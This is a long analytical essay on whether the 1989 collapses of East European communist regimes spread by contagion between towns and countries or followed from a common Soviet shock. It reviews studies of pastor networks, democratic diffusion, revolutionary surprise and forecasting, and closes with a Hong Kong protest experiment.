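*Networks of Dissent* (Buggle, Deter and Lange, 2025) tests the idea that news travelled through personal contacts. It reconstructs the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors and counts two towns as connected if their pastors had known each other from earlier study or work. It then compares these connections with weekly protest records for 645 towns and cities. When a town was connected to one with protests, its own chance of a protest in the following week rose by up to 4.9 percentage points.

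That is a large relative increase, because most towns had no protest in most weeks. The Berlin School of Economics' *How Did a Group of Pastors Help Bring Down a Dictatorship?* puts it at more than 60%, which implies that the usual weekly chance was below about 8%. Links to Leipzig had a stronger effect, as did links to towns far from Leipzig, where news of the marches was harder to get.

Buggle and colleagues have two answers to the objection that rebellious pastors may have sought out rebellious towns and befriended one another. First, they repeated the analysis using only contacts from pastors' first jobs, which the church usually assigned. Second, they looked at pairs of pastors who had studied or worked in the same place a few years apart. These pastors had never met, though they probably shared much of the outlook of that college or parish, and their towns did not show the same effect.

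This is the best evidence so far that protest in one East German town made protest in another more likely. A shock that hit the whole country at once would not produce protests that followed pastors' friendships. Neither would a shock confined to towns of a certain type, if the pairs whose pastors just missed each other resembled the pairs whose pastors overlapped. Pastors who overlapped were closer in age than those who missed each other, so they might have reacted more alike to the same events. But that would explain the result only if their similarity led to protests a week apart rather than at the same time.

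The researchers also found that pastors' contacts had a larger effect on protest in towns where heavy industry had caused bad pollution and people were already angry about it. The combined view predicts this, because a structural cause that lowers thresholds should make people easier to influence. If pollution and contacts had each added to protest separately, the contacts would have had the same effect in clean and polluted towns.

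Contacts still helped protests to spread where the Stasi, the secret police, had many informants. But the Stasi put more effort into places where it expected trouble, so a district with many informants and many protests could make it look as if surveillance provoked people, when the informants were there because people were already restless. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, faced the same problem when they studied whether jailing opponents in the 1980s affected protest in 1989. They relied on the Stasi's district offices being largely autonomous, and they collected data on its surveillance operations to account for how much opposition each area already had.

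The pastor study measures influence between towns, so it does not show why any particular person joined. A pastor may have passed on news that protest was widespread, which is Lohmann's mechanism. He may have said that the police were holding back, which would have made people feel safer. Or he may only have lent a church hall and suggested a date, in which case thresholds need not have played a role.

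Buggle and colleagues estimate that without these networks there would have been about 30% fewer protests in the ten weeks of the revolution, or roughly 380 instead of the recorded 566. Berliner Zeitung asks whether the remaining 70% would still have been enough to bring the system down. The estimate doesn't settle this. If towns responded to one another only weakly, losing that many protests might have slowed the revolution without changing its result. But if there was a tipping point, the result would depend on which protests were missing, because losing a few early ones could have stopped the rest.

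## Did revolt spread between countries, or did one shock hit them all?

Pastors' contacts helped protest spread from one East German town to another. It is harder to tell whether revolt also spread from Poland to East Germany, or from East Germany to Czechoslovakia, because these governments all lost the promise of Soviet military help at about the same time.

The political scientist Kurt Weyland sets out the imitation account, in which discontented people see another country change its government, take inspiration and challenge their own rulers, and each success encourages the next attempt. In the rival account, the citizens of each country were reacting to Moscow. Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, note that fear of Soviet intervention was generally enough to deter reform in Eastern Europe until Gorbachev adopted the "Sinatra doctrine",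 which let the allies do things their own way. Without that fear, six unpopular governments could have fallen within months of one another even if their citizens had known nothing about events in neighboring countries.

### How a shared shock can pass for contagion

Suppose six countries never influence one another. In an ordinary year, each government has a 2% chance of falling. In one year out of forty, a foreign protector withdraws and the chance rises to 60% for all of them. For simplicity, a government can fall more than once. A researcher who pools the forty years without knowing about the protector will find that a government has a 27% chance of falling in a year when a given neighbour falls, and a 2.6% chance when that neighbour survives. The risk is about ten times higher when the neighbour falls because both governments are more likely to fall in the year the protector withdraws.

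Adding a marker for the year of the withdrawal removes the false contagion. But if the governments also influenced one another during that year, the marker may remove much of the real contagion too. Counting only neighbours that fell the year before doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a shock may take several years to have its full effect.

The answer also depends on what is supposed to have spread. Protest, the overthrow of a ruler and the founding of a new kind of government are separate events. In 1848 and 2011 protest crossed borders quickly, but few of the countries it reached became lasting democracies. Evidence that democracy doesn't spread by example would therefore not settle whether protest does.

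### A theory in two steps

Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, separate the fall of an old regime from the choice of a new one. They argue that economic shocks bring dictatorships down, because rulers run out of money for patronage and police, and that such shocks tend to hit neighbouring countries at the same time. Once a dictatorship has fallen, democratic neighbours make it more likely that a democracy will replace it. The published version, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), adds international political shocks as another cause of the fall of dictatorships.

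The 2014 version follows 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. It counts a country as a democracy if the country chooses its leaders in free and fair elections and at least half of its adult men can vote. An autocracy breaks down if its leader loses office irregularly, for example in a coup, or if the country becomes a democracy. In an average year, 7.8% of autocracies broke down. Nearly a quarter of those, or about 2% of all autocracies, became democracies.

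Their main measure of economic shock is a country's average growth in income per head over the previous three years. These shocks cluster among neighbouring countries. Only 8% of autocracies were in a growth crisis when none of their neighbours was, compared with 68% when all of them were.

Most earlier researchers measured the influence of neighbours by the share of neighbouring countries that were democracies. Houle and colleagues object that this would make Mexico's democratisation in 2000 evidence of contagion from the United States, which had been a democracy for two centuries. They prefer the change in that share over the previous one, two or three years. They count a country as a neighbour if it shares a border or lies within 400 miles by water.

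They then estimate two linked equations, one for whether an autocracy falls and one for whether a fallen autocracy becomes a democracy. Slow growth made a fall more likely, while neither the number of democratic neighbours nor recent changes in it had a detectable effect. But if half of a country's neighbours had become democracies in the past year, a fallen autocracy had about a 50% chance of becoming one too, roughly double the average. Changes among neighbours over two or three years had no clear effect.

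The growth effect is modest. A severe contraction was associated with about a 10% yearly chance of breakdown, compared with an average of 7.8%. If six unconnected autocracies each had a 10% chance of falling in a given year, the chance that all six would fall that year would be one in a million. Economic shocks of this size may help explain why breakdowns cluster over decades, but they fall far short of explaining the 1989 collapses.

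Houle and colleagues also use rainfall to isolate changes in growth that politics could not have caused. With this method, the estimated effect of growth on breakdown is about 17 times larger. They acknowledge that rainfall predicts growth in farming better than in industry, so this result has little bearing on economies like East Germany's.

The evidence that neighbours don't affect the first step is also weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect of neighbours that democratised in the past year has a wide margin of error. If half of an average autocracy's neighbours had just democratised, the data are compatible with a yearly chance of breakdown between about 4% and 11%. At the top of that range, contagion would matter as much as a severe recession.

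Their explanation for the missing effect is also consistent with influence between countries. They argue that rulers, like protesters, learn from foreign revolutions, and that the governments of Libya and Syria became more repressive after the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. In East Germany, both the protesters and the politburo were watching Poland. If both groups learn from events abroad, those events can raise the risk of collapse in one country and lower it in another, and an average effect near zero would conceal both changes.

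Houle and Kayser (2019) extend the data to 2014 in *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* and again conclude that common shocks, economic or political, bring regimes down before neighbours influence the replacement. They were responding to Brancati and Lucardi, who had found no empirical support for the claim that pro-democracy protests spread from country to country. Brancati and Lucardi's result bears more directly on the cascade explanation than most of the others because it concerns protest itself. It describes an average, so a few waves could still have spread by example. It is also compatible with the pastor study, since few people have the kind of close contacts abroad that carried protest between East German towns.

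### Why other researchers find diffusion

Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They score every country's political freedom each year from 1972 to 1996 on a scale from 2 to 14. They define the pressure on a country as the average gap between its neighbours' scores and its own. In their most demanding model, a country that is one point less free than its neighbours moves about a quarter of a point towards them in a year, if it changes at all.

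That proviso matters because most countries do not change in most years. Brinks and Coppedge therefore estimate separately whether a country changes and, if it does, how far and in which direction. They find evidence that neighbours influence the size and direction of change, but to their surprise, instability among a country's neighbours made change itself slightly less likely. They suggest that governments may respond to instability nearby by clamping down.

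The year 1989 had a much larger effect on whether countries changed. In this sample, scores changed in about 27% of cases. For a country with that average chance of change, the estimated effect of 1989 raises the chance to roughly 58%, whatever its neighbours were doing. That looks like a common shock, although rapid contagion within the year could also have contributed.

Brinks and Coppedge say that a country must be ready to move before pressure from its neighbours can have an effect. Despite its title, their article therefore supports something close to the two-step theory.

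Gleditsch and Ward disagree more sharply with Houle and colleagues. They find that an autocracy was less likely to survive if a country within 500 km became a democracy, and if more of the countries in that radius were already democracies. Neither growth nor their measure of trade shocks affected whether autocracies became democracies, though they had limited data on trade shocks.

| Study | Period | Measure of neighbours' influence | Outcome | Main result |
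|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinks and Coppedge | 1972–1996 | Average gap in freedom between a country and its neighbours | Size and direction of change in freedom | Countries move towards their neighbours' level |
| Gleditsch and Ward | 1951–1998, with a longer test from 1875 | Share of nearby countries that are democracies, and whether a nearby country becomes one | Whether an autocracy becomes a democracy | Both measures matter, but growth does not |
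| Houle and colleagues | 1875–2004 | Recent change in the share of neighbours that are democracies | Whether an autocracy falls, and then what replaces it | Shocks matter for the fall, and neighbours for the replacement |

The disagreement comes partly from modelling choices, such as whether to measure how democratic the neighbours are or how much they have recently changed. A neighbour can stay democratic for decades, so its level of democracy cannot explain why a government falls in a particular year. East Germany bordered a much freer country for forty years, and the gap was about as wide in 1979 as in 1989. When Houle and colleagues tried both measures on transitions to democracy, the estimated effect of a change in the past year was at least as large as the effect of the level, but more than twice as uncertain.

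Another choice is whether to treat a transition to democracy as one event or as two, the fall of a dictatorship and its replacement by a democracy. Suppose neighbours have no influence on whether a dictatorship falls, but double the chance that a democracy replaces it. The overall chance of a transition then doubles, and a researcher who studies only that total will conclude that neighbours bring about transitions. Gleditsch and Ward's result could arise in this way, in which case it would not show that a neighbour's example brought down a government.

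According to Houle and colleagues, Gleditsch and Ward test whether a neighbour's transition raises the chance of a transition in the same year, which is the pattern that a shared shock created in the invented example. Their control for the global share of democracies would not remove the effect of a sudden shock to one region. However, the effect of neighbours remained when they repeated the longer test without the East European countries under Soviet influence, so the collapses of 1989 alone did not create their result. A defender of the common-shock explanation would have to find similar shocks elsewhere.

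Houle and colleagues cite the Latin American debt crisis as one such shock, noting that the region had twelve transitions to democracy between 1979 and 1986. But four of the twelve, in Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru, came in 1979 and 1980, before Mexico's default set off the crisis in 1982. Their African example fits better, since about 80% of the continent's economies were in severe crisis in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and a wave of democratisation followed.

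### Shocks from the great powers

Moscow's withdrawal was a political shock, so it belongs with a different set of theories. Gunitsky (2014) argues in *From Shocks to Waves* that waves of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century followed abrupt shifts in power among the leading states. Such a shift can let a victorious power impose its system on others, help a rising power win allies through trade and patronage, or persuade people abroad to copy a system that seems to work better. Gunitsky finds that these shifts shaped the waves independently of domestic conditions and of influence between neighbours. A later article, *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), classifies thirteen democratic waves partly by the origin of the external shock.

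Houle and colleagues added a marker for the years of Gunitsky's pro-democracy shocks (1917–22, 1939–47 and 1989–95), and their results did not change. This shows that the Cold War's end does not account for their findings about growth and neighbours, but it does little to explain the collapses in Eastern Europe. The last period begins with those collapses, and the loss of six allies was a large part of the Soviet Union's fall in rank. Using the period to explain the collapses would therefore partly be using the outcome to explain itself. Gorbachev's change of policy is a better candidate for the cause because it came earlier.

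The copying mechanism also makes it harder to distinguish a shock from imitation. If Soviet decline made people in Prague and Sofia think that communism had failed, they were responding to a common shock, but if Poland's elections helped persuade them, they were also learning from a neighbour.

### When an example makes up for weak conditions

The later revolutions in Serbia (2000), Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005) are a clearer case of borrowing. After the Serbian opposition combined an election victory with street protest, activists in other post-communist countries used the same combination. Beissinger (2007), in *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena*, calls such events modular, meaning that participants largely copy others' earlier success. A shared economic crisis would not explain why activists in several countries used the same tactics.

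Beissinger argues that the example of several earlier successes abroad can make up for weaker structural conditions, so a country that lacks strong conditions for revolution may still have one if it comes late enough. In his account, governing elites may either abandon the government as successes accumulate elsewhere or study those successes to learn how to prevent the next one.

The trade-off also fits the earlier worked example, in which an event too small to start a cascade at a mean threshold of 35% was large enough at 30%. Economic decline could lower the mean by those five points, but so could news that a similar government had just fallen. After such news, a country whose economy alone would have left the mean at 35% might be as vulnerable as one whose economy had lowered it to 30%.

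The order of events in 1989 is consistent with this idea. Poland and Hungary had the best-organised oppositions and moved first, while Bulgaria and Romania had very little organised opposition and came near the end. But the order would be much the same if one shock had hit all six countries and the weakest governments had given way first.

Bunce and Wolchik (2006) cite the similarity of the communist systems as one reason political change spread so readily among them. A Czech could reasonably treat events in East Germany, much more than events in Spain, as a guide to what was possible in Prague. But the same similarity would also have made the governments respond alike to the loss of Soviet support. That makes it hard to tell spread from a shared shock, the same difficulty Shalizi and Thomas found with friends who think alike. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, still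 sees a need to connect revolutionary processes with the structural factors beneath them.

### What this implies for 1989

Jay Ulfelder examined 43 recent openings of dictatorships and judged that diffusion had played a key role in seven, six of them in Mongolia and the East European countries formerly under Soviet influence. Houle and colleagues, who do not apply their own economic theory to Eastern Europe, attribute these six to the end of the Brezhnev doctrine instead. They suggest that the East European governments would probably have fallen sooner without the threat of a Soviet invasion. This is a reasonable reading, but diffusion and a common shock predict much the same thing in these cases, and Houle and colleagues' statistical model does not test their explanation.

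Yearly data are also too coarse for 1989. Houle and colleagues date Poland's transition to 1989, those of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria to 1990, and Romania's to 1991. East Germany is missing, presumably because it had joined West Germany by the end of 1990. These dates record when each country met their definition of democracy, which may be long after its old rulers fell. Romania appears to follow Bulgaria by a year, although Ceaușescu fell only six weeks after Zhivkov. A yearly test could therefore mistake a difference in election dates for contagion. It could also miss the weeks in autumn 1989 when any contagion would have been fastest.

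People also recognized the Soviet withdrawal gradually and at different times. Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that nations should be free to choose their own systems, but East Europeans had reason to distrust speeches. A Soviet spokesman coined the phrase "Sinatra doctrine" only in late October 1989, two months after Poland got a Solidarity prime minister. People could judge whether Moscow meant what Gorbachev had said by seeing what happened to the first country that tested it.

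Suppose that in the spring of 1989 a Czech thought it equally likely that Moscow would or would not still use force to keep its allies communist. If it would, she put the chance of its tolerating a Solidarity-led government at only 10%. If it would not, she was sure it would tolerate one. After the new Polish government took office without Soviet intervention, her estimate that Moscow would still use force should fall to

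0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to anyone who was unsure of Soviet intentions. Moscow's policy was a common cause, and the Polish example helped to reveal it. On this account, neither was enough alone. Poland's success would have added much less if Gorbachev had convinced everyone from the start, but if he had still been willing to send tanks, a Polish attempt would have frightened the neighbouring countries, as the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia did.

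Albania's communist rulers had broken with Moscow in 1961 and left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, so they had no Soviet guarantee to lose. Albanians were sheltered from the main shock, but not from news of what was happening elsewhere. Student protests in December 1990 led the ruling party to allow opposition parties, and Houle and colleagues date the country's transition to 1992. This is weak evidence of influence between countries, because Albania was very poor, its economy was failing, and it moved more than a year after the others. Romania is a similar but less clear case. It was in the Warsaw Pact, but Soviet troops had left in 1958, and Ceaușescu had refused to join the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

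Countries also influenced one another in ways other than imitation. Brinks and Coppedge mention the pressure that Hungary's open border put on the East German government as part of the movement towards democracy. The open border changed what East Germans could do, whether or not they admired Hungarian reform. A study that looked only for imitation would miss this effect. Attributing everything to Moscow would also leave out Hungary's own decision, although Gorbachev's tolerance made that decision much safer.

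The evidence of copying is clearest in what followed the collapses. After Poland's Round Table, Hungary held one in the summer of 1989, East Germany opened one that December, and Bulgaria opened one in January 1990. The loss of Soviet protection does not explain why politicians in several countries adopted the same format and name for their negotiations. This is what we would expect from the two-step theory, in which imitation affects the choice of a new system more than the fall of the old one.

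Houle and colleagues list Lithuania and Latvia among the transitions to democracy that followed the Soviet Union's breakup in 1991, but none of the five Central Asian republics. Unlike the Central Asian republics, the Baltic states were close to established democracies. The two groups also differed in wealth, religion and history, so their neighbours may explain only part of the contrast.

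## Does the surprise of 1989 count as evidence for a cascade?

Almost nobody expected the communist governments to fall in 1989, including people who had studied them for decades. Kuran thinks a theory of revolution has to explain this surprise, and his own does. In his theory, people hide their opposition, so nobody can tell how close a government is to collapse until some of them stop hiding it. But the surprise is evidence that a cascade was at work only if the rival explanations would have led people to expect the collapses.

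### Surprise beforehand, inevitability afterwards

Before 1989, Kuran gathered evidence of surprise from the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. On the eve of the French Revolution, Louis XVI saw the middle class, which was about to lead the revolt, as his strongest base of support. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that revolution would come to Russia only after his own generation had died. Three days before the Romanovs fell, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following May, the Empress had to ask who Khomeini was.

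Afterwards, these revolutions seemed to have been coming all along. Tocqueville showed how little the French court had suspected, yet he also wrote that chance had played no part in the outbreak. Kuran argues that a successful revolution brings hidden conflicts into the open, and historians then assume that people at the time could have seen them. According to a summary of *Now out of Never*, people who join a growing movement late also revise their own histories, portraying themselves as long-standing opponents of the regime.

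The literature on 1989 fits this description. A review of it in The New York Review of Books says that everyone has a favourite cause. Poles and Catholics emphasise the Polish pope, for example, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian communists who opened the border.

But Kuran chose his three cases because they were surprises. He compares his approach to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. That is a reasonable way to study sudden revolutions, but it cannot show how often revolutions are sudden or how often observers predicted one that never came.

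### What East Germans said they had expected

For 1989, Kuran had better evidence than diplomats' cables. He persuaded Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, the director of the West German polling firm Allensbach, to have its February and March 1990 survey ask East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said it had come as a complete surprise.

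People answering in 1990 knew the outcome, which tends to distort memory. Kuran draws on two 1975 studies by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, the second with Ruth Beyth. In the first, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those told the British had won put it well above half. In the second, students estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened.

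Hindsight should therefore have led East Germans to exaggerate how much they had foreseen. If one in ten of those who were surprised later forgot it, the true share who were surprised was about 84% rather than 76%. Lohmann raised the same problem about the Leipzig survey, and it also weakens Opp's reply, which again relies on answers from 1990. The Allensbach answers go in the opposite direction from the bias, so they deserve more trust.

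However, the poll does not show what surprised people. An East German might have been surprised by how many of her neighbours opposed the government, as Kuran's theory requires, but she might equally have been surprised that Moscow let its allies go or that the police in Leipzig did not shoot. The wording adds to the ambiguity, since someone who had expected a violent uprising could truthfully say that a peaceful one surprised her.

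There is some evidence that observers were slow to believe in the Soviet change. In the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Scholar Interviews*, the historian Gale Stokes recalls enormous scepticism in official circles that Gorbachev was "the real deal". If officials discounted the Soviet change, a common shock could have surprised them even without Eastern Europeans hiding their opinions.

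Some people did become more hopeful before the outcome was known. German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reports that the share of West Germans who expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989. Its editors attribute the rise to reform in the Soviet Union and Poland. Another 44% were unsure in 1989, so many people had noticed change without knowing where it would lead. However, the survey asked about reunification rather than revolution, and West Germans were watching from outside.

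### Surprise without hidden preferences

Kuran's account depends on observers not knowing what people privately wanted. Yet the West German government had years of Infratest reports on private opinion, and the events of 1989 still surprised it because it didn't know how people would act.

Preference falsification may also be smaller than Kuran's theory suggests. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent research suggesting that people in today's autocracies conceal less from pollsters than scholars commonly assume. Some of this work uses list experiments, in which researchers ask how many statements on a list a person agrees with, but not which ones, and add a sensitive statement to the list for a random half of the sample. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Ordinary questions seem to work better than this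 method in some settings. These findings come from other countries, so they do not show that East Germans were candid, but they make it less safe to assume that an autocracy's opinion polls are worthless.

Cascades are also less inherently unpredictable than the argument from surprise implies. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, slightly erratic crowds of 100 reached full participation every time, so an observer who knew the distribution of thresholds could have predicted the result. But nobody knows the distribution. In the earlier worked example, the calm state disappears when the mean threshold falls to just over 29%. An observer who estimates the mean at 35%, give or take five points, and knows that it is falling by one point a year can say only that the government will fall between one and eleven years from now. The month would probably surprise her even if chance had no influence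 on it.

Nor does a sudden collapse require anyone to imitate anyone else. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of models by the physicist Serge Galam, suggests a different mechanism for the fall of the communist parties. Members at the bottom of a party form groups of four, and each group elects a representative by majority vote. The representatives form groups of four in turn, and so on to the top. A two–two tie keeps the current leadership's side in place. If a share p of one level opposes the leadership, the share at the next level is

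p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p),

which is the chance that at least three people in a group of four are opponents. The two shares are equal when p is about 77%. Below that, opposition shrinks as it moves up the hierarchy, and above it, opposition grows. If 70% of ordinary members are opponents, practically none are left after six levels. If 80% are, the figure after six levels is 99.7%. Opinion at the bottom could drift for decades without any visible effect at the top and then replace the whole leadership within a few points.

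This model describes communist parties poorly, because leaders largely chose their subordinates, whatever the rules said. But it still shows that surprise can occur without a cascade. Everyone in the model votes honestly, without looking at what others do, yet a person watching the leadership would be as surprised as Kuran's observers were.

### Collins's forecast

At least one sociologist, Collins, predicted the breakup of the Soviet empire. In the 1970s he developed a theory of how states gain and lose territory. Its first two principles, as Welsh summarises them, are that larger and richer states tend to expand, and that states at the edge of a region have an advantage over those in the middle, which face enemies on several sides. A state that expands too far loses this advantage and has to defend more territory than its resources allow. According to *On collapse of USSR*, a post on a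 sociologists' mailing list, Collins held that defeat in distant wars then makes the government lose legitimacy.

Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, describes how Collins applied this to the Soviet Union, predicting that it would collapse in the next 30 to 50 years because it had lost its position at the edge and could not protect its very long border. Collins presented the forecast in 1980 and, as Sanderson (1995) recalled on the same mailing list, published it in his 1986 book *Weberian Sociological Theory*. Sanderson adds that Sovietologists thought Collins was "nuts". An article Collins wrote with David Waller in 1992 updates the argument, but it does not count as a forecast because it came out after the collapse.

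Economic statistics did not point the same way. *The Truth About the Soviet Union* (2011), a Foreign Policy essay republished by KUNC, says that the Soviet economy grew by an average of 1.9% a year between 1981 and 1985, and that no key indicator suggested a rapidly approaching disaster. Another copy of the essay, *The Greatest of Surprises* (Berfrois), says that virtually no Western expert foresaw the collapse. A forecaster who relied on growth figures would have had little reason for alarm, so Collins deserves credit for looking at something else.

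How much credit Collins deserves depends partly on what he meant. If he meant that the collapse would come in 30 to 50 years, between 2010 and 2030, he was about two decades off. If he meant that it would come within 50 years, he was right, but a forecast that broad is easier to get right by luck. If a large empire had a 1% chance of breaking up in any given year, someone who picked one at random and predicted its breakup within 50 years would be right 39% of the time. Sanderson thought that Collins had made a real prediction but might have been lucky, and he was not convinced by the explanation behind it.

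Collins also had to add a condition, a much stronger economy, to explain why the United States lost a distant war in Vietnam without collapsing. The condition follows from his principle about resources, but the forecaster still has to judge how strong an economy must be. Understanding Society's *Large predictions in history* (2013) says a prediction of this kind can rest on a theory of the underlying processes, which lets the forecaster model what happens next. Collins's theory gives the direction of change but not the rate, so nobody can use it to calculate a date.

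Even if his theory is right, it mainly concerns the empire's centre. It explains why Moscow no longer had the resources to hold Eastern Europe, so it accounts for the common shock. It doesn't show whether people in Leipzig marched because they saw others marching.

### The 1995 symposium

The *American Journal of Sociology* published both positions in a May 1995 symposium on prediction. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that hidden preferences would keep revolutions unpredictable. Collins replied with the Soviet case. He claimed that geopolitical theory can predict a breakup to within a few decades, and that the few days of mass mobilisation in which a government falls hide the slower structural shift that made the fall possible.

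These claims are compatible. A forecast published in 1986 refutes the idea that nobody could have seen the Soviet collapse coming, but it does not help anyone predict the week in which a crowd fills a square. Collins showed, at most, that someone with the right theory could see the slow part of the process, while Kuran showed that participants and experts repeatedly failed to see the fast part. The title of Kuran and Goldstone (1992), *Explanatory Success Does Not Imply Predictive Power*, had already stated the general point.

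The historical sociologist Charles Tilly thought it made little sense to ask whether revolution in general is predictable, because revolutions do not repeat one standard sequence. He thought researchers should look instead for causes that operate in many settings and combine differently each time. On that view, people influencing one another is one such cause, and the number of people the revolution surprised doesn't show whether it operated in Leipzig.

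In a comment on the main articles, Alejandro Portes noted that sociologists had explained past revolutions persuasively but had been much less successful at anticipating new ones. The French sociologist Chazel also gives the case for unpredictability some credit, because he thinks too much uncertainty remains, above all about whether people will mobilise. He credits the historian Nikki Keddie with opening the debate through her work on Iran, and with the idea that events with drastic consequences need not have comparably important causes.

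Later events have supported Kuran's prediction of further surprises. He applied his argument to the Arab uprisings of 2011 in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*. But there is another explanation for that surprise. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) describes the political scientist Gregory Gause's argument that a shared Arab identity helps to explain both why the protests began at almost the same time and why specialists on the region did not expect them. A specialist could have judged each country's internal opposition correctly and still have missed how much people would identify with protesters elsewhere.

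### Predicting the country and predicting the year

Statistical forecasting offers a fairer test than individual predictions, because forecasters have to count their failures. Jack Goldstone and his colleagues published the best-known model in 2010, using data on instability around the world from 1955 to 2003. The model could distinguish countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years in advance, with over 80% accuracy. It used only a few variables, of which the type of political regime was the most powerful.

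Because instability is rare, 80% accuracy is less useful than it appears. If four of 160 countries will become unstable in a given year, a model that is right about 80% of both groups will identify about three of the four and wrongly flag 31 of the other 156. Each flagged country then has about a 9% chance of becoming unstable that year and, if the risk stays the same, about a 62% chance over ten years. Models of this kind can identify a group of countries in which trouble is likely within a decade, roughly the precision Collins claimed for his theory.

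The Goldstone model is also limited because it predicts civil wars and reversals of democracy, not peaceful transitions to democracy like Czechoslovakia's. Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder studied events more like those of 1989 in a 2017 article on major nonviolent uprisings. They tested models based on grievances, modernisation, resources for organising and political opportunity, and found that structural conditions were of limited help in forecasting where and when uprisings would begin. If they are right, the common summary that structure predicts the place but not the date overstates how well structure predicts the place, at least for uprisings like those of 1989.

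Individual scholars have sometimes named the right place. Foran (1997), in *The future of revolutions at the fin-de-siècle*, suggested that revolution might come soon in Egypt, though he put a question mark after the country's name. Mass protests brought down Egypt's president 14 years later. One success picked out afterwards proves little, for the reasons Fischhoff's experiments illustrate.

Newer models treat where and when an event will happen as separate problems. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) uses split-population duration models to forecast cases in which a leader loses power outside the normal rules. These models estimate the chance that a country is at risk and, if it is, how soon the event will come. In a made-up example, if a country has a 50% chance of being at risk, and an at-risk country has a 2% chance of losing its leader this way in a given month, the forecast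 for that month is 1%.

The paper gives a reason the second number is hard to improve. Structural conditions create the potential for a revolution, but some initial protest has to occur, and the outcome then depends heavily on how the army responds. Forecasters usually learn about the protest and the army's response too late. In East Germany, the best early information about the army and police came from Leipzig on the evening of 9 October.

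Adding more data has helped only somewhat. In 2021, Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo, economists at the International Monetary Fund, trained a machine-learning model on more than 340 indicators for 125 countries. It correctly forecast unrest in the following year about two-thirds of the time. The best predictors included a high level of existing unrest, food price inflation and mobile phone use.

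### How much the surprise proves

The combined account implies that forecasters will be better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when they will collapse. The same would be true if an unforeseen common shock hit countries that were already weak. If Gorbachev's decision was hard to predict, so were its consequences, and the weakest governments would still have fallen first.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how little the surprise helps to distinguish the explanations. The table treats them as alternatives, and its third column gives, for each explanation, the chance that the collapses would have surprised people if it were true.

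| Explanation | Belief before considering the surprise | Chance of surprise | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay that observers could see and date | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| A common shock that few people foresaw | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| A cascade among people who hid their views | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The surprise counts heavily against the first explanation, the structural account in which economic decline by itself set a date for the collapse, because it would then be hard to explain why so many well-informed people missed it. But the surprise favours a cascade only slightly over a common shock, since both would have surprised almost everybody. Someone who thinks a cascade is much more likely than a hidden shock to cause surprise would see stronger evidence for the cascade, but the scepticism about Gorbachev makes that view hard to defend.

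A more informative comparison would start after the shock was public. By late October 1989, Moscow had made its policy fairly clear. For forecasters who understood that policy, knowing the previous week's turnout should have improved the forecast if marchers were influencing one another, but helped little if people were responding only to the policy. Dated predictions from that autumn, such as those in embassy cables and newspapers, might allow a rough version of this test.

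Even a clear finding that one Monday's turnout in Leipzig predicted the next would leave room for doubt about a cascade because, as in the reflection problem, the same anger or the same police retreat could have caused both.

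## Which research designs have separated influence from shared causes in protests?

To find out whether one Monday's crowd brought out the next, a researcher would need people to expect crowds of different sizes for reasons unrelated to their anger or to the police. Little in the 1989 record meets this condition, apart from the pastors' first postings. To meet it, researchers studying later protests have used a random draw, pupils who changed schools, the home towns of one entrepreneur's fellow students, and lightning.

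### Telling students how many others would march

Hong Kong's democrats marched every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment around the 2016 march with students at one Hong Kong university. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go, and paid them for accurate guesses of the share of other students in the study who planned to. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students and asked everyone how many would actually turn up. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone, and 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

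Students were randomly assigned to see the figure, so the two groups had much the same opinions, friends and news. This removes both the reflection problem and homophily. But the figure raised the expectations of students who had guessed too low and lowered those of students who had guessed too high. The researchers analyzed these students separately because an average over everyone could have hidden both effects.

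| Student's first guess | Effect of the figure on expected turnout | Marched without seeing the figure | Marched after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Overall, each additional percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points.

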